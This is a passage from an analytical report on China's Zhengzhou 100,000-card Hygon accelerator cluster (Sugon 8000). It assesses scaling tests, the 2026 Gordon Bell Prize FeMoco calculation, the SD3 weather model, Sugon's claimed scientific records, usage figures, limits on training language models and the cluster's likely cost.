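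FBPIC's weak-scaling result is more worrying, because each card keeps the same amount of work in this test, which should limit the share of time spent on the exchange. FBPIC kept 35.5% of its efficiency on eight cards, and going from four cards to eight raised its total output by only 4%. The dHybridR code kept 86% to 97% of its efficiency in the same kind of test.

The eight-card runs were the only ones to use two servers, but they sent too little data for network bandwidth to be the main cause of the slowdown. Over a whole run, the cards sent about 53 gigabytes across each edge, or roughly 100 megabytes a step, half in each direction. One scaleFabric port could carry that in about a millisecond at full speed, yet the step for the fixed problem became 94 ms longer. Most of the extra time must have gone to something else, such as copying data between the cards and the ordinary processors,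 or waiting for another card to catch up. Fan and colleagues found that some cards spent 25% of the run in communication routines and others 68%, but their measuring tool could not separate transfers from waiting.

The researchers plan to improve how the cards exchange data and to let the cards keep calculating while they do so. The poor scaling may therefore come mostly from the current program, so it is weak evidence against Sugon's network. It also can't be used to predict how 60,000 cards would behave, because failed cards and congested switches rarely affect a job on two servers.

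### AI programs on an earlier Hygon card

The best public accounts of AI work on Hygon hardware describe an earlier card, the K100 AI, with no indication that it was in Zhengzhou. They are still useful because the BW1000 uses software from the same family.

Chen, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators*, used AI agents to get the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash running on K100 AI cards. The agents started from the manufacturer's adaptation for the BW1000 of SGLang, a program for serving language models. Their first working version took 113 ms to produce each token (a word or part of one) for a single user with a 128,000-token input. Further tuning cut this to 43 ms, or about 23 tokens a second. With eight users and shorter inputs, the time fell from 196 to 109 ms.

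The tuned system still took 140 seconds to process the long text before producing its first token. Chen and colleagues also worked with Nvidia's A800, but they give no A800 times for the same workloads, so their figures don't show which card is faster. The first correct version took 2.6 times as long as the tuned one, so knowing that a model "runs" on a card reveals little about its speed. 赵 (2026) reports in *国家超算互联网助两项成果夺冠入围2026年戈登·贝尔奖* that the supercomputing network's operators have adapted more than 2,300 open models to its hardware. Users would need to know how many of these have also been tuned.

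*JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of JuZhou 1.0, a small image generator for phones, on 224 K100 AI cards. In the software the developers first received, several operations gave inaccurate numbers or could not calculate the gradients used to correct the network's weights. A missing gradient usually stops the program, but an inaccurate one may only make the model learn badly, which is much harder to notice.

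The team corrected these operations with help from Sugon's engineers. The model scored 0.70 on a standard test of whether images match their descriptions, against 0.55 for the much larger SDXL, so the training worked. But the network that generates the images has only 385 million weights and fits easily on one card. Training a large language model would be a much harder test of the hardware and its links.

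These accounts support 卢's view, published in the trade press, that the next difficulty for the Zhengzhou cluster was adapting software to it, not raising its peak speed. They also suggest that the difficulty is mostly labour, since a fairly small team got the program working in each case, though one needed the manufacturer's engineers.

### Runs on thousands of cards

Han and colleagues simulated reactor steel on all of ORISE, which has about 28,000 older Hygon accelerators. In a strong-scaling test, their program ran 52 times as fast on the whole machine as on 128 servers. It used 55 times as many servers, so its efficiency was about 95%.

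FBPIC reached 12% on eight newer cards. The steel simulation scales much better because it divides the metal into hundreds of thousands of separate blocks, and servers exchange no data while processing their own blocks. The test shows that tens of thousands of Hygon cards can stay busy for a whole job, but it puts almost no load on the network. The program reached 80 PFLOPS, which Han and colleagues describe as 40% of the machine's FP64 peak. However, it did that arithmetic in FP32 and FP16, and hardware usually runs FP32 at least twice as fast as FP64, so the program probably reached 20% or less of the speed available to it.

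The weather model SD3 is a better test, because the cards running it have to exchange data at every step. On 24,576 accelerators in Zhengzhou, it simulated the whole globe at 1.5-kilometre resolution and covered up to 205.7 days of weather per day of computing, according to 赵. At that rate, a ten-day forecast takes 70 minutes. The job needed at least three of Sugon's 10,240-card units, so it must have used the network between them. This is the best evidence so far that a program that exchanges data this often can use a large part of the cluster, although the throughput figure does not show how much time the cards spent waiting.

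The measurement with the most cards comes from a quantum-chemistry program that won a supercomputing prize in November. The technology outlet 智东西 (2026), in *中国异构计算何以“顶天立地”？*, reports a weak-scaling efficiency of 94.9% in BF16 when the program went from one card to 45,000, and 93.93% in a test on the whole machine. A single-card baseline makes the test demanding, since FBPIC had already lost a quarter of its efficiency by the second card. But efficiency is relative to the program's own speed on one card, so a program that uses each card poorly can still have high efficiency. The prize paper's abstract gives sustained speeds, but 赵 (2026) explains in *祝贺！十人中国超算团队摘下2026年戈登·贝尔奖* that they come from LineShine, the other machine the team used, so they do not show how well the program uses Zhengzhou's cards.

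## Scientific results credited to the cluster

The best-known result credited to the Zhengzhou cluster is a quantum-chemistry calculation that won the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for scientific supercomputing. Its published speeds come from LineShine, not Zhengzhou, and the announcements include no figure for the accuracy of the answer. In January, a team led from Caltech had already estimated the energy of a standard model of the same molecule to about the accuracy chemists need, with far less hardware. Sugon's October list of results is good evidence that researchers in many fields run very large simulations on the cluster. But two of the claimed records look weak, and about half of the listed results are from simulations that didn't use AI.

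### The prize-winning problem

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awarded the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize on 19 November to ten researchers led by the University of Science and Technology of China. ACM's announcement, reprinted in *10-Member Team Drawn from Chinese Institutions Wins 2026 Gordon Bell Prize* (Swayne, 2026), credits them with the first "exascale" classical solution to the problem. A "classical" solution runs on an ordinary computer rather than a quantum one. Other researchers had already solved versions of the problem on smaller machines, so the claim to be first applies only at exascale.

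The molecule is the iron-molybdenum cofactor, or FeMoco, a cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum, nine sulphur and one carbon. It sits inside nitrogenase, the enzyme that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Chemists know where its atoms are but still disagree about the behaviour of its electrons, which control the reaction.

Chemists make the problem manageable by selecting the electrons most involved in bonding and magnetism and a limited number of orbitals (the regions those electrons can occupy). Most researchers now use the selection that Li, Li, Dattani and colleagues (2018) proposed in *The electronic complexity of the ground-state of the FeMo cofactor of nitrogenase*, which has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals. 智东西 gives the same numbers for the prize calculation.

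The quantum state of a molecule's electrons assigns a number, called an amplitude, to every possible arrangement of the electrons in the orbitals. This model has about 10<sup>35</sup> arrangements. Storing one eight-byte number for each would take about 10<sup>20</sup> times the memory of the July cluster, so any method has to represent the state much more compactly.

### How a neural network represents a quantum state

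The prize team used a neural network for this. The network takes a list of 152 zeros and ones, two for each orbital, that records where the electrons are, and it outputs the amplitude of that arrangement. Its weights therefore describe the entire state, and the program can calculate any amplitude as needed.

The weights start out more or less random, and the program improves them in a loop. It begins by drawing a sample of arrangements, choosing each with a probability proportional to the square of its amplitude. For every arrangement *n* in the sample, it then calculates a "local energy":

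local energy of *n* = sum over *m* of H(*n*, *m*) × amplitude of *m* ÷ amplitude of *n*

H describes the forces on the electrons and links each arrangement *n* only to arrangements in which at most two electrons have moved. In this model, each *n* is still linked to up to 1.8 million arrangements, so the calculation needs a lot of computing. The program averages the local energies to estimate the energy of the whole state, adjusts the weights to lower that energy, and then draws a new sample.

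This works because no state can have a lower energy than the molecule's true ground state. Apart from sampling errors, a lower calculated energy is always closer to the true value. But the calculated energy alone isn't enough to determine how large the remaining error is.

*Spin-adapted neural-network backflow for symmetry-preserving simulations of strongly correlated electrons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied a method of this type to the same model. Its network had about 1.6 million weights, tiny by modern AI standards, but reached a lower energy than a recent conventional calculation that needed over a billion parameters.

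They also found that a low energy can be misleading. Electrons have spin, which makes each one act like a small magnet, and the ground state has a known total spin. An ordinary network reached almost the same energy as their improved one, but its value for the square of the total spin was off by 11.3 from the correct value of 3.75, because it had mixed in states with the wrong total spin. The prize team may have avoided this problem, but it reported neither the spin nor the energy in its announcements.

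Sampling also divides easily between accelerators. Each card can draw its own arrangements and calculate their local energies, and the cards then combine their averages and weight corrections. For a neural network as small as Li and Wu's, the corrections would total a few megabytes. This small amount of data makes the program's weak-scaling efficiency of about 95% on 45,000 Zhengzhou cards believable, but the test may therefore have put little load on the cluster's interconnect.

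### The January calculation and the missing accuracy

In *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) had already estimated the ground-state energy of the 113-electron model. They aimed for chemical accuracy, an error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), which is small enough for useful predictions about reactions. An earlier attempt had been off by an estimated 63 kcal/mol.

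Zhai and colleagues made progress by treating the problem as one of ranking candidates by energy. The magnetism of each iron atom can point up or down, which gives 35 possible patterns. Some irons also carry an extra electron that can sit in one of several orbitals, which raises the number of candidates to 78,750. The team found that each low-energy state is fairly simple once a calculation starts from the right candidate. They ran hundreds of calculations that needed little computing power, discarded the candidates with high energies and used more accurate methods on the rest.

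For the final estimate, the researchers used two methods that tend to fail for different reasons, and the results agreed closely. The density matrix renormalization group (DMRG) represents the state as a chain of linked tables and works poorly when the electrons are strongly entangled, so that one part of the state depends heavily on the others. Coupled cluster theory starts from one simple arrangement of the electrons and adds corrections, so it works poorly when the true state is far from that arrangement.

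The accuracy depends partly on extrapolation. The energy from the largest DMRG run, which is a strict upper bound, was 8.76 kcal/mol above the final estimate, and the best coupled cluster calculation was about 3 kcal/mol above it. Zhai and colleagues reached the final estimate by fitting curves to a series of increasingly accurate results and extrapolating. Their estimated uncertainty of about 1 kcal/mol is reasonable, but it is not a proven bound.

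This calculation needed little hardware by the standards of the prize. *exa-dmrg* (2026) lists a DMRG run with the same settings on 24 servers with 2,304 processor cores. The paper's own DMRG program ran the same model on up to 256 GPUs at 3.9 PFLOPS. The prize team reached more than 370 times that speed, but higher speed alone does not make an answer more accurate, because the methods need very different amounts of arithmetic to reach the same accuracy.

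Zhai and colleagues put the energy of the published version of the model at −22140.4091 hartrees, the unit chemists use for such totals. If the prize team used that version, comparing the team's energy with this figure would show how accurate its result is. Chemical accuracy means being within 0.0016 hartrees of the true value.

Without that number, the team's comparison with quantum computers is also hard to assess. *中国科大联合团队获超算大奖* (Hefei Evening News, 2026) reported that the calculation took 105 minutes, about a fifth of the best theoretical estimate for a future quantum computer. That puts the quantum estimate at nearly nine hours, in line with the "hours or days" in *The Role of Quantum Computing in Advancing Scientific High-Performance Computing* (2025). But such estimates normally assume that the quantum computer reaches chemical accuracy, so a faster calculation would be much less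 impressive if its answer were less accurate.

The January result had already weakened the argument that this molecule needs a quantum computer, and Quanta Magazine's *Key Chemistry Question Answered, No Quantum Computer Required* (2026) presented it that way to general readers. Quantum Frontiers' *The FeMo-cofactor and classical and quantum computing* (2026) adds the more general objection that a quantum computer also needs a good initial guess at the state. It therefore has an exponential advantage only if ordinary computers can find good guesses easily but improving those guesses is exponentially hard for them. Nobody has found convincing evidence that molecules like FeMoco meet this condition.

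The prize project may still have produced something new for chemistry. 赵 reported that the team studied both the resting molecule and its intermediates, the forms it takes during the reaction, whereas Zhai and colleagues studied only the resting state. Accurate energies for the intermediates would help chemists work out how the enzyme breaks nitrogen apart, but the public accounts don't describe any such finding. The January paper, by contrast, reports that several magnetic patterns have the same energy to within chemical accuracy, although recent studies using methods that need less computation had focused on one of them as the ground state.

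The 113-electron model is mainly a standard test of methods, and even an exact solution to it would not fully describe the enzyme. Zhai and colleagues point out that the model omits other orbitals, the surrounding protein and the motion of the atoms, and that experiments cannot measure its total energy.

### Which machine earned the prize

The paper's abstract, as Swayne quotes it, mentions two machines, LineShine and "China's New-generation Intelligent Super-computer" (CNIS). The speeds are for 20,480 LineShine nodes, which sustained 1.456 EFLOPS in double precision, or 58.9% of their peak, and 5.626 EFLOPS in mixed precision. 赵 identified CNIS as Sugon 8000 from a statement by Sugon and other public information. This is very probably right, since Sugon would be unlikely to claim a prize project that had not used its machine.

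Accounts of the prize differ on which machine to credit. 第一财经's *问鼎戈登·贝尔奖 曙光8000实现超算应用新突破* (2026), which relays a CCTV report, credits Sugon 8000 and leaves out LineShine. 赵 wrote in an article on the supercomputing network that the team had relied on the Zhengzhou cluster throughout development. Swayne's summary mentions only LineShine's speed. The team probably developed and scaled the program in Zhengzhou and set its published speed record on LineShine. Hefei Evening News does not name the machine used for the 105-minute run.

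The Zhengzhou figures don't include a sustained speed, but it may have been modest. According to 智东西, the prize program ran more than three times as fast on a server with accelerators as on one with only ordinary processors. Fan and colleagues' plasma tests used four accelerators per server, which would give each server a peak FP64 speed of 120 TFLOPS, compared with probably less than ten for ordinary processors alone. If the prize program ran on similar servers, a threefold gain means that it did much of its work on the ordinary processors or spent much of its time waiting for data.

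The 45,000-card test would also have fitted on the cluster in April, when it had 60,000 cards. 智东西 reports a further test on "the whole machine" but gives no card count, so that test could have used 60,000 cards or 100,000.

### SD3 and weather at 1.5 kilometres

SD3, a global weather model from the Chinese company Zhongke Tianji, was a finalist for a separate award, the Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling. It divides the atmosphere into columns 1.5 kilometres apart. Most global forecasting models use a spacing of around ten kilometres, which is too coarse to represent individual thunderstorms, so they estimate the storms' average effect with simplified formulas. At 1.5 kilometres, a model can simulate large storm clouds directly.

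Halving the spacing increases the work eightfold, because there are four times as many columns and the time steps usually have to be half as long. Going from 9 kilometres to 1.5 takes about 216 times the work. SD3 has roughly 227 million columns. On the 24,576 cards of its largest reported run, each card would handle an area about the size of Slovenia. If each time step covers ten seconds of weather, the reported speed of 205.7 simulated days per day means the cards finish a step and exchange data with their neighbours about every 49 milliseconds.

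SD3 doesn't hold the record for resolution. insideHPC's *At SC25, 26-Member Team Wins ACM Gordon Bell Prize* (2025) reports that the 2025 climate prize went to a simulation of the full Earth system at 1 kilometre. Simulating the atmosphere alone at that spacing takes over three times as much computation as at 1.5 kilometres. SD3 also had strong competition in 2026, including a climate project nominated with Germany's Jülich Supercomputing Centre (*JSC Involved in two “Gordon Bell Prize” Nominations*, 2026).

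赵 reports that SD3 beats the leading European and American models, IFS and GFS, on "several key indicators", but does not specify the indicators, the period or the resolution at which SD3 ran. Better performance would matter more to forecasters than a finer grid, which does not guarantee a better forecast because errors in the initial observations grow with time at any grid spacing. 赵 also describes the model as proven by years of operational use, most of which must predate the Zhengzhou cluster.

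Zhongke Tianji could feasibly test the claim by rerunning a ten-day forecast for every day of the past year, a total of 3,650 simulated days. At the reported speed, this would take the 24,576 cards about 18 days. Anyone could then compare the forecasts with the actual weather.

### The October list

Sugon presented ten results from the cluster at a conference in Shenzhen in October. Sugon engineer Bu Jingde told 卢 that the company had picked representative cases from 15 fields, covering advanced research and daily operations. The lists 卢 and 赵 published contain eleven items, so Sugon probably counted two weather systems as one. Neither list includes a scientific paper, a date or an exact card count for any result.

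These programs are also unusually well supported. Cao Zhennan, a Sugon vice-president, told 卢 that optimising an application in depth can take dozens of the company's staff, and sometimes one or two hundred. Wang and Ma (2026) reported in *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* that more than 300 applications had been extensively optimised and that over 20 ran on the full system. New users therefore can't assume that an ordinary program will get the same results.

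#### 3.6 trillion atoms

Molecular dynamics simulates the motion of atoms in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second, and each step requires calculating the force on every atom. Quantum mechanics gives accurate forces but is practical for only a few hundred atoms, while simple formulas are fast but much less accurate. A learned force field is a compromise between the two. Researchers use quantum mechanics to calculate the forces in many small groups of atoms, then train a neural network to predict the force on each atom from the positions of its neighbours.

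The materials-software company Longxun Kuangteng (龙讯旷腾) and its partners used such a force field, from a package called MatPL. Bu told 赵 that the simulation had grown from 40 billion atoms to 3.6 trillion. That number is physically plausible, since 100,000 cards would each hold 36 million atoms, with about 1,800 bytes of memory per atom. In silicon, 3.6 trillion atoms would form a cube about 0.004 millimetres wide. According to 卢, one reason to simulate this many atoms is that the simulation could include a complete junction inside a semiconductor device.

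Zhao's article calls this the first simulation of a trillion atoms with quantum-mechanical accuracy. The accuracy qualifier is essential because German researchers simulated about 20 trillion atoms in 2019 with a much simpler force field. The narrower claim may well be true, but "quantum-mechanical accuracy" refers to the small groups of atoms used for training and testing. No one can check a trillion atoms against a direct quantum calculation, and a force field can be wrong about arrangements of atoms absent from its training data.

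Sugon has not published how much physical time the simulation covered. Simulating a nanosecond takes about a million steps, or more than eleven days even at one second per step. Many processes that interest materials scientists last longer than a nanosecond. A few hundred steps are enough to set a size record but would be unlikely to show how a material cracks or a device heats up.

#### The digital brain

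Fudan University's digital brain simulates neurons that exchange short electrical signals, or spikes, through connections called synapses. 赵 called it the world's first at the scale of 100 billion neurons. 卢 pointed out that Sugon had rounded up and that Fudan's own figures are 86 billion neurons, the usual estimate for a human brain, and about 100 trillion synapses.

The claim to be first does not hold for neuron count. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu et al., 2026) cites an earlier model, Digital Brain, that also had 86 billion neurons, with 47.8 trillion synapses, and ran on 14,012 GPUs. The name and numbers match a model that Fudan itself published in 2024, before the Zhengzhou cluster existed. The new version seems to have doubled the synapses.

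Even that may not be a first, because Feng and colleagues simulated a brain model of the same size as Fudan's, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on LineShine. Without dates for both runs, it is impossible to tell which came first. The LineShine team has published far more about its run, including the number of nodes (18,432), the methods and a weak-scaling efficiency of 91%. For the Zhengzhou run, Bu gave only a scale of "tens of thousands" of cards.

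The job needs so many accelerators partly because of memory. At eight bytes per synapse, the connections alone would fill the memory of 12,500 BW1000s. The LineShine program saves space by regenerating synapses from a formula as needed. Communication is also difficult because each neuron sends tiny messages to others all over the machine. On LineShine, the average message was 357 bytes, much too short to use the network efficiently, and the program reached only about 1% of the processors' peak speed. A brain simulation is therefore a good test of a cluster's network, and Fudan's run would be valuable evidence about Zhengzhou if the team published its timings.

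The number of synapses means less for neuroscience than it might seem. Brain scans show roughly how strongly one region connects to another, but not individual synapses. Feng and colleagues generate the detailed wiring to fit such scans, so a model with twice as many synapses contains no more measurements of a real brain. The model would become a scientific result if it predicted something researchers could check, such as the effect of a drug or an electrical stimulus, but Sugon's list mentions no such prediction.

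#### Rocket exhaust

Xi'an Jiaotong University and its partners simulated a rocket's exhaust plume by dividing the gas into 6.774 trillion cells. The program stores the density, velocity and energy of the gas in each cell and calculates how much flows into neighbouring cells during each step. A coarse grid would blur the plume's thin shock waves and fine turbulence. Five FP64 numbers per cell take 271 terabytes of memory, which would fit on about 4,200 cards, though real programs need several times more.

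赵's article calls this the world's largest known simulation of its kind, which is doubtful. In 2025, a team led from the Georgia Institute of Technology simulated the exhaust of a rocket with many engines on over 200 trillion grid points, about thirty times as many. The claim could be true in a narrower sense if the Chinese team included more physics, such as combustion, or used a more accurate method, but neither 赵 nor 卢 defines "of its kind" that narrowly.

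Engineers care more about the plume's effects on the rocket than about the cell count. A useful result would be a prediction of how much the exhaust heats the rocket's base, checked against measurements from an engine test.

#### 4.2 trillion particles of dark matter

The National Astronomical Observatories' Qianyan simulation follows 4.2 trillion particles, each representing a huge mass of dark matter, as gravity gathers them into the clumps where galaxies form. Its size has a clearer scientific purpose than in most of the other records, because more particles let astronomers simulate a larger part of the universe or include smaller galaxies, and new sky surveys need both.

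A count of 4.2 trillion particles is close to the largest for this type of simulation, but not far ahead of earlier work. The main simulation for the European Space Agency's Euclid galaxy survey had about 4.1 trillion dark-matter particles. Rumsey (2025) reported that in late 2024 American researchers finished what was then the largest astrophysical simulation of the universe. That run also included gas, which requires much more computation per particle. ALCF's *Argonne researchers and supercomputers contribute to four projects named Gordon Bell Prize* lists cosmological simulation among the subjects of the 2025 finalists.

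Zhao's article quotes unnamed international experts as calling the Qianyan simulation a new limit for numerical cosmology. The simulation is one of the few items on the list that Zhao explicitly says ran on Sugon 8000. It could be very useful if the observatories release its data, whether or not it holds a record.

#### The other results

The table gives the remaining items with the claims as 赵 and 卢 reported them. The classification is an estimate from their short descriptions.

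| Result and institution | Type of work | Claim | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological molecules, University of Science and Technology of China and others | probably mixed | 5.22 billion atoms, with the accuracy of a demanding quantum method called RPA | also used the Jiuzhang quantum computer, whose share of the work is unpublished |
| "Virtual maize", China Agricultural University | unclear | cuts plant breeding from over ten years to a few | must be a forecast |
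| Turbulence near a wall, a national aircraft-flow laboratory | mixed | accurate solution of the most difficult case of flow in a channel | no measure of the difficulty given |
| Seismic waves, Sinopec's Shengli oilfield | conventional | about ten billion grid points, development over 30% more efficient | a first for China only, in engineering use |
| Global weather at 5 km, China Meteorological Administration | conventional | ten-day forecast in under an hour | plausible, since SD3 reports similar speed on a much finer grid |
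| Fengqing V1.0 forecasts, National Meteorological Centre | AI | in daily use, better overall than comparable European models | no scores given |
| swLFS ocean forecasts, Laoshan Laboratory | conventional | world's first at 1 km, more accurate over five days than the Mercator system | may have begun on another machine |

The maize claim, like much of the list, has a timing problem. When Sugon presented these results, the cluster had been running for eight months, and at full size for only three, so no one could have used it to breed a new variety over several years. The university presumably means that its model should make such breeding possible.

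The ocean model's name begins with "sw", a prefix Chinese developers often give to programs written for the Sunway supercomputers, an older domestic line with different processors. Neither list makes clear whether the team moved the program to Zhengzhou and ran it there at full resolution, or set the record on a Sunway machine and used Zhengzhou for later work.

The least spectacular results may be the most useful. The rocket simulation has more than 500 times as many cells as Sinopec's grid has points, but oil companies use calculations like Sinopec's to decide where to drill. Fengqing already produces operational forecasts, so meteorologists can compare them with the actual weather every day.

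### How much of the work is AI

Of the eleven items, one is mainly AI: Fengqing, which learned to forecast from past weather. Three probably mix AI with conventional methods: the trillion-atom simulation, the work on biological molecules and the turbulence study. Six are conventional simulations, if the digital brain counts as one. Its neurons imitate biological ones and do not learn a task, although 卢 lists it among the projects that combine AI and simulation. The maize model could belong in any group. Of the two prize projects, the winner is a mixture and SD3 is conventional.

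By this count, four or five of the eleven items involve AI, or five or six if the brain item is included. This fits Bu's statement that more than 40% of the cluster's applications need both kinds of computing, but it is a weak check because Sugon chose the list. His figure also counts programs, not computing time, so a weather service that runs every day and a student's test job would each count as one. AI's share of the cluster's computing time could be much higher or lower.

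The mixed projects also use AI differently from a company that trains a language model. Their networks can be very small, like Li and Wu's, which has 1.6 million weights, but the program evaluates them very many times inside a larger calculation. This helps explain how Wang and Ma could report over 20 applications on the full system only three months after Li Bin said that no large AI model could yet run on 100,000 cards. Most of these applications are probably simulations, some of which contain small networks.

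"AI for science" therefore accurately describes a large minority of the known applications. The Zhengzhou cluster looks more like a general scientific supercomputer with strong support for AI. Among its large runs that depend on the network, the best documented is SD3, a conventional weather model.

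## Use, customers and cost: operating and company records

Sugon reported that users had filled the Zhengzhou cluster within a week of its July opening. This is evidence of demand, but not of how much useful work the cards did. AI companies have trained models there on about 10,000 cards at a time, but none has used all 100,000. Company accounts suggest that the cluster cost between 8 and 20 billion yuan (roughly $1.1 to $2.9 billion) and that Sugon probably does not own it.

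### Full load and jobs per day

The usage figures come from three announcements. 赵 (2026) covered Sugon's launch of the full machine in *国内首个十万卡AI算力集群“登峰”来了*. *曙光8000上线首周实现满载运行* (2026), from the financial news service 人民财讯, reported operating data that Sugon released a week later at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Wang and Ma reported the October figures.

| Date in 2026 | Applications | Use of the machine |
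|---|---|---|
| 10 July | over 300 optimised, in more than 20 fields | over 70 had run at the 10,000-card scale |
| 18 July | nearly 1,000 adapted | full load in the first week, over 150,000 jobs a day on average, over 500,000 on the busiest day |
| 18 October | over 300 "key" applications extensively optimised, in more than 30 fields | over 20 ran on the full system |

An adapted application runs on the hardware, and an optimised one is also tuned for speed. This distinction probably explains why Sugon counted nearly 1,000 applications eight days after counting 300. The number of optimised applications barely changed between July and October, though the number of fields rose by half.

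A job is one request that a user submits to the scheduler, and it can be anything from a one-minute test on a single card to a month of training on 10,240 cards. One hundred thousand cards provide 2.4 million card-hours a day, so if all of them were busy, 150,000 jobs would average 16 card-hours each. On the busiest day the average would be under five. If the machine was full on both kinds of day, the peak in job numbers came from smaller jobs, not more work. Ten day-long training runs on 10,000 cards each would fill the cluster, but 500,000 one-minute tests on single cards would use only 0.35% of its daily capacity.

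The peak also did little to test the scheduler. It works out to about six jobs a second, while Sugon claims in its bond filing that the scheduling software can handle more than 10,000 tasks a second.

"Full load" normally means that the scheduler has assigned every available card to a user. Sugon did not define the term or say how many cards were available, and two weeks later the state planning agency still said only that "several tens of thousands" were in stable operation. Even with every card assigned, useful output could be far below peak. The values in this table are invented to show how the losses multiply.

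| Measure | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation | share of cards assigned to jobs | 95% |
| Activity | share of the assigned time in which a card is computing | 80% |
| Efficiency | speed while computing, as a share of the card's peak | 35% |
| Retained work | share of the computing not lost to failures and restarts | 90% |

A cluster with these values would look almost full but deliver 24% of its theoretical maximum. The operator could publish all four values from its own logs, but would need to separate FP64 jobs from AI jobs because the two have different theoretical peaks.

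The timing also makes the first week less impressive. The site had been running 60,000 cards since April, so many users must have had programs ready. The business commentator 伯虎财经 made a similar point in *首周应用爆满，曙光8000跨过产业化门槛* (2026), attributing the rush to demand that had built up during earlier work on applications. The commentator is enthusiastic about the cluster but concedes that a full first week does not prove the business model, and lists what investors should still check: whether the load lasts, how well the cards are used, what each task costs, and how much of the demand comes from lasting research and commercial work. The October announcement did not include any of this information.

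### Training and serving language models

Li Bin gave the most informative account of AI work on the cluster when Yang interviewed him in July. He said that leading Chinese AI companies had completed full pretraining of their latest models at the scale of 10,000 accelerator cards. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text or other data. The models included language models and "world models", which predict how a scene will change.

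Li did not name the companies or give the models' sizes. SenseTime and Daxiao Robotics are candidates, since they signed partnership agreements with Sugon in December 2025 that covered world models. Nobody has linked a released model to the Zhengzhou cluster, so outsiders cannot judge how well the training went.

Ten thousand cards are enough to train a serious model. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. Suppose a model uses 40 billion weights at a time and learns from 15 trillion tokens:

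6 × 40 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

One 10,240-card unit would finish in 24 to 48 days, assuming 35% efficiency and the BW1000's estimated BF16 peak of 244 to 488 TFLOPS. Most Chinese developers would therefore gain little from using the whole cluster for one model. A model that needed fifteen times as much computing would take the same unit one to two years, so its developer would want all 100,000 cards.

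Li acknowledged that no large model could yet run at that scale. He told Yang that even a team given 100,000 cards would struggle to get more performance out of them. Slower communication and more frequent failures are part of the reason, and the way developers divide up a large model causes two further problems.

First, each training step has a limited amount of work to divide among the cards. If a developer processes 16 million tokens before updating the weights, an even split gives each card about 1,600 tokens on 10,240 cards but only about 160 on 102,400. With fewer tokens to process, the cards spend more of each step reading weights and exchanging results. Processing more tokens per step helps only up to a point.

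Second, many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Developers spread the experts over different cards, split large multiplications between cards, and run several copies of the whole arrangement on different text. Sugon warns in its bond filing that combining these three methods produces many small messages and frequent pauses for all the cards to synchronise. Cards can end up waiting for each other indefinitely, or sit idle while a few experts handle most of the tokens. Sugon plans to copy busy experts onto more cards and move less-used ones elsewhere. The warning and the plan concern its smaller AI machines, but the difficulty grows with the number of cards.

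One of Sugon's targets for its next generation of clusters is to cut the time for diagnosing a routine fault to under 30 minutes. At the failure rate Meta reported, a job on 100,000 cards would fail every half hour, so engineers meeting that target would barely finish one diagnosis before the next failure. The job would need spare cards and software that switches to them automatically.

Serving a trained model is much easier to spread across many cards, because each group of cards can answer different users independently. Li said the cluster already offered over 400 models online. In May, Sugon had reported adapting over 400 models to its DeepAI software, so Li may have been counting the models in a software catalogue rather than those in heavy use.

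He also estimated that the cluster could meet 5 to 10% of China's demand for tokens if it did nothing else. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, put that demand at over 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. That share would be 7 to 14 trillion tokens a day, or 810 to 1,620 a second from each card. For a model that uses 30 billion weights per token, each card would need to deliver 49 to 97 TFLOPS, which is 10 to 40% of its estimated peak.

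That is possible but optimistic. The total very probably includes users' input as well as the models' output, and a card can process input in large batches, which is far more efficient than generating one token at a time. Smaller models would also make the target easier. But demand had grown by 40% in the three months to March, so 5 to 10% of the July total would be considerably more work. Li's figure is a capacity estimate, and Sugon has not published how many tokens the cluster actually serves.

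### Access, prices and users

Users of the national supercomputing network can rent cards to run their own programs, use preinstalled software, or send requests to a hosted model. The network's scheduler finds suitable cards, queues the job and returns the results, so a user in another city does not need an agreement with the Zhengzhou site.

The network's founders wanted it to earn its own money. Its consortium, 超算互联网联合体 (2024), wrote in *超算互联网白皮书* that computing suppliers, operators and software developers should cooperate to bring in lasting funds. It also wanted China to judge its supercomputers by what people achieve with them instead of by their speed. Under this model, a small engineering firm would pay for a finished simulation without learning how to run a supercomputer.

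Sugon says the cluster is open to universities, research institutions, companies and individuals, but neither its July launch statement nor the October one gives a price per card-hour. SCNet's website has a trial zone, and the core node opened with offers for new users. Many Chinese cities also issue computing vouchers that pay part of a company's bill. The announcements do not show how much of the cluster's use is free or subsidised. Without that information, "full load" is hard to interpret, because researchers with simulations waiting will fill almost any machine if the time is cheap enough.

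The known users are mostly research groups whose results Sugon has publicised, along with the unnamed AI companies. In the bond filing, Sugon lists the target customers for its large clusters as the builders and operators of computing centres and big internet companies. These customers buy the machines, and the researchers and firms on the network rent time on them, so heavy use of the Zhengzhou cluster does not necessarily bring Sugon more revenue.

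### An estimate of the cost

Sugon has not published the cluster's price. Chinese public buyers normally publish the winning bid, which would be the best substitute, but the buyer is unknown. Hygon's revenue gives a rough idea instead. CPUs and accelerators make up 99.92% of its sales, according to 何 (2026) in *一季度预计高速增长，CPU+DCU双轮驱动公司成长*.

The useful comparison is between the twelve months before the main deliveries and the twelve months that probably included them.

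- Hygon's revenue for 2025 was 14.38 billion yuan, up 56.9%, according to 海光信息's *2025年度环境、社会和公司治理(ESG)报告* (2026). That implies 9.16 billion for 2024.
- For the first half of 2025 it was 5.46 billion, up 45.2%, as 熊 and 艾 (2025) reported in *业绩稳步增长，架构设计持续升级、服务器生态稳步推进*. That implies 3.76 billion for the first half of 2024.
- For the first half of 2026 it rose by 66.5%, according to DIGITIMES's *China AI chip demand lifts Hygon revenue 67%, Sugon profit 34%* (2026), which makes about 9.10 billion.

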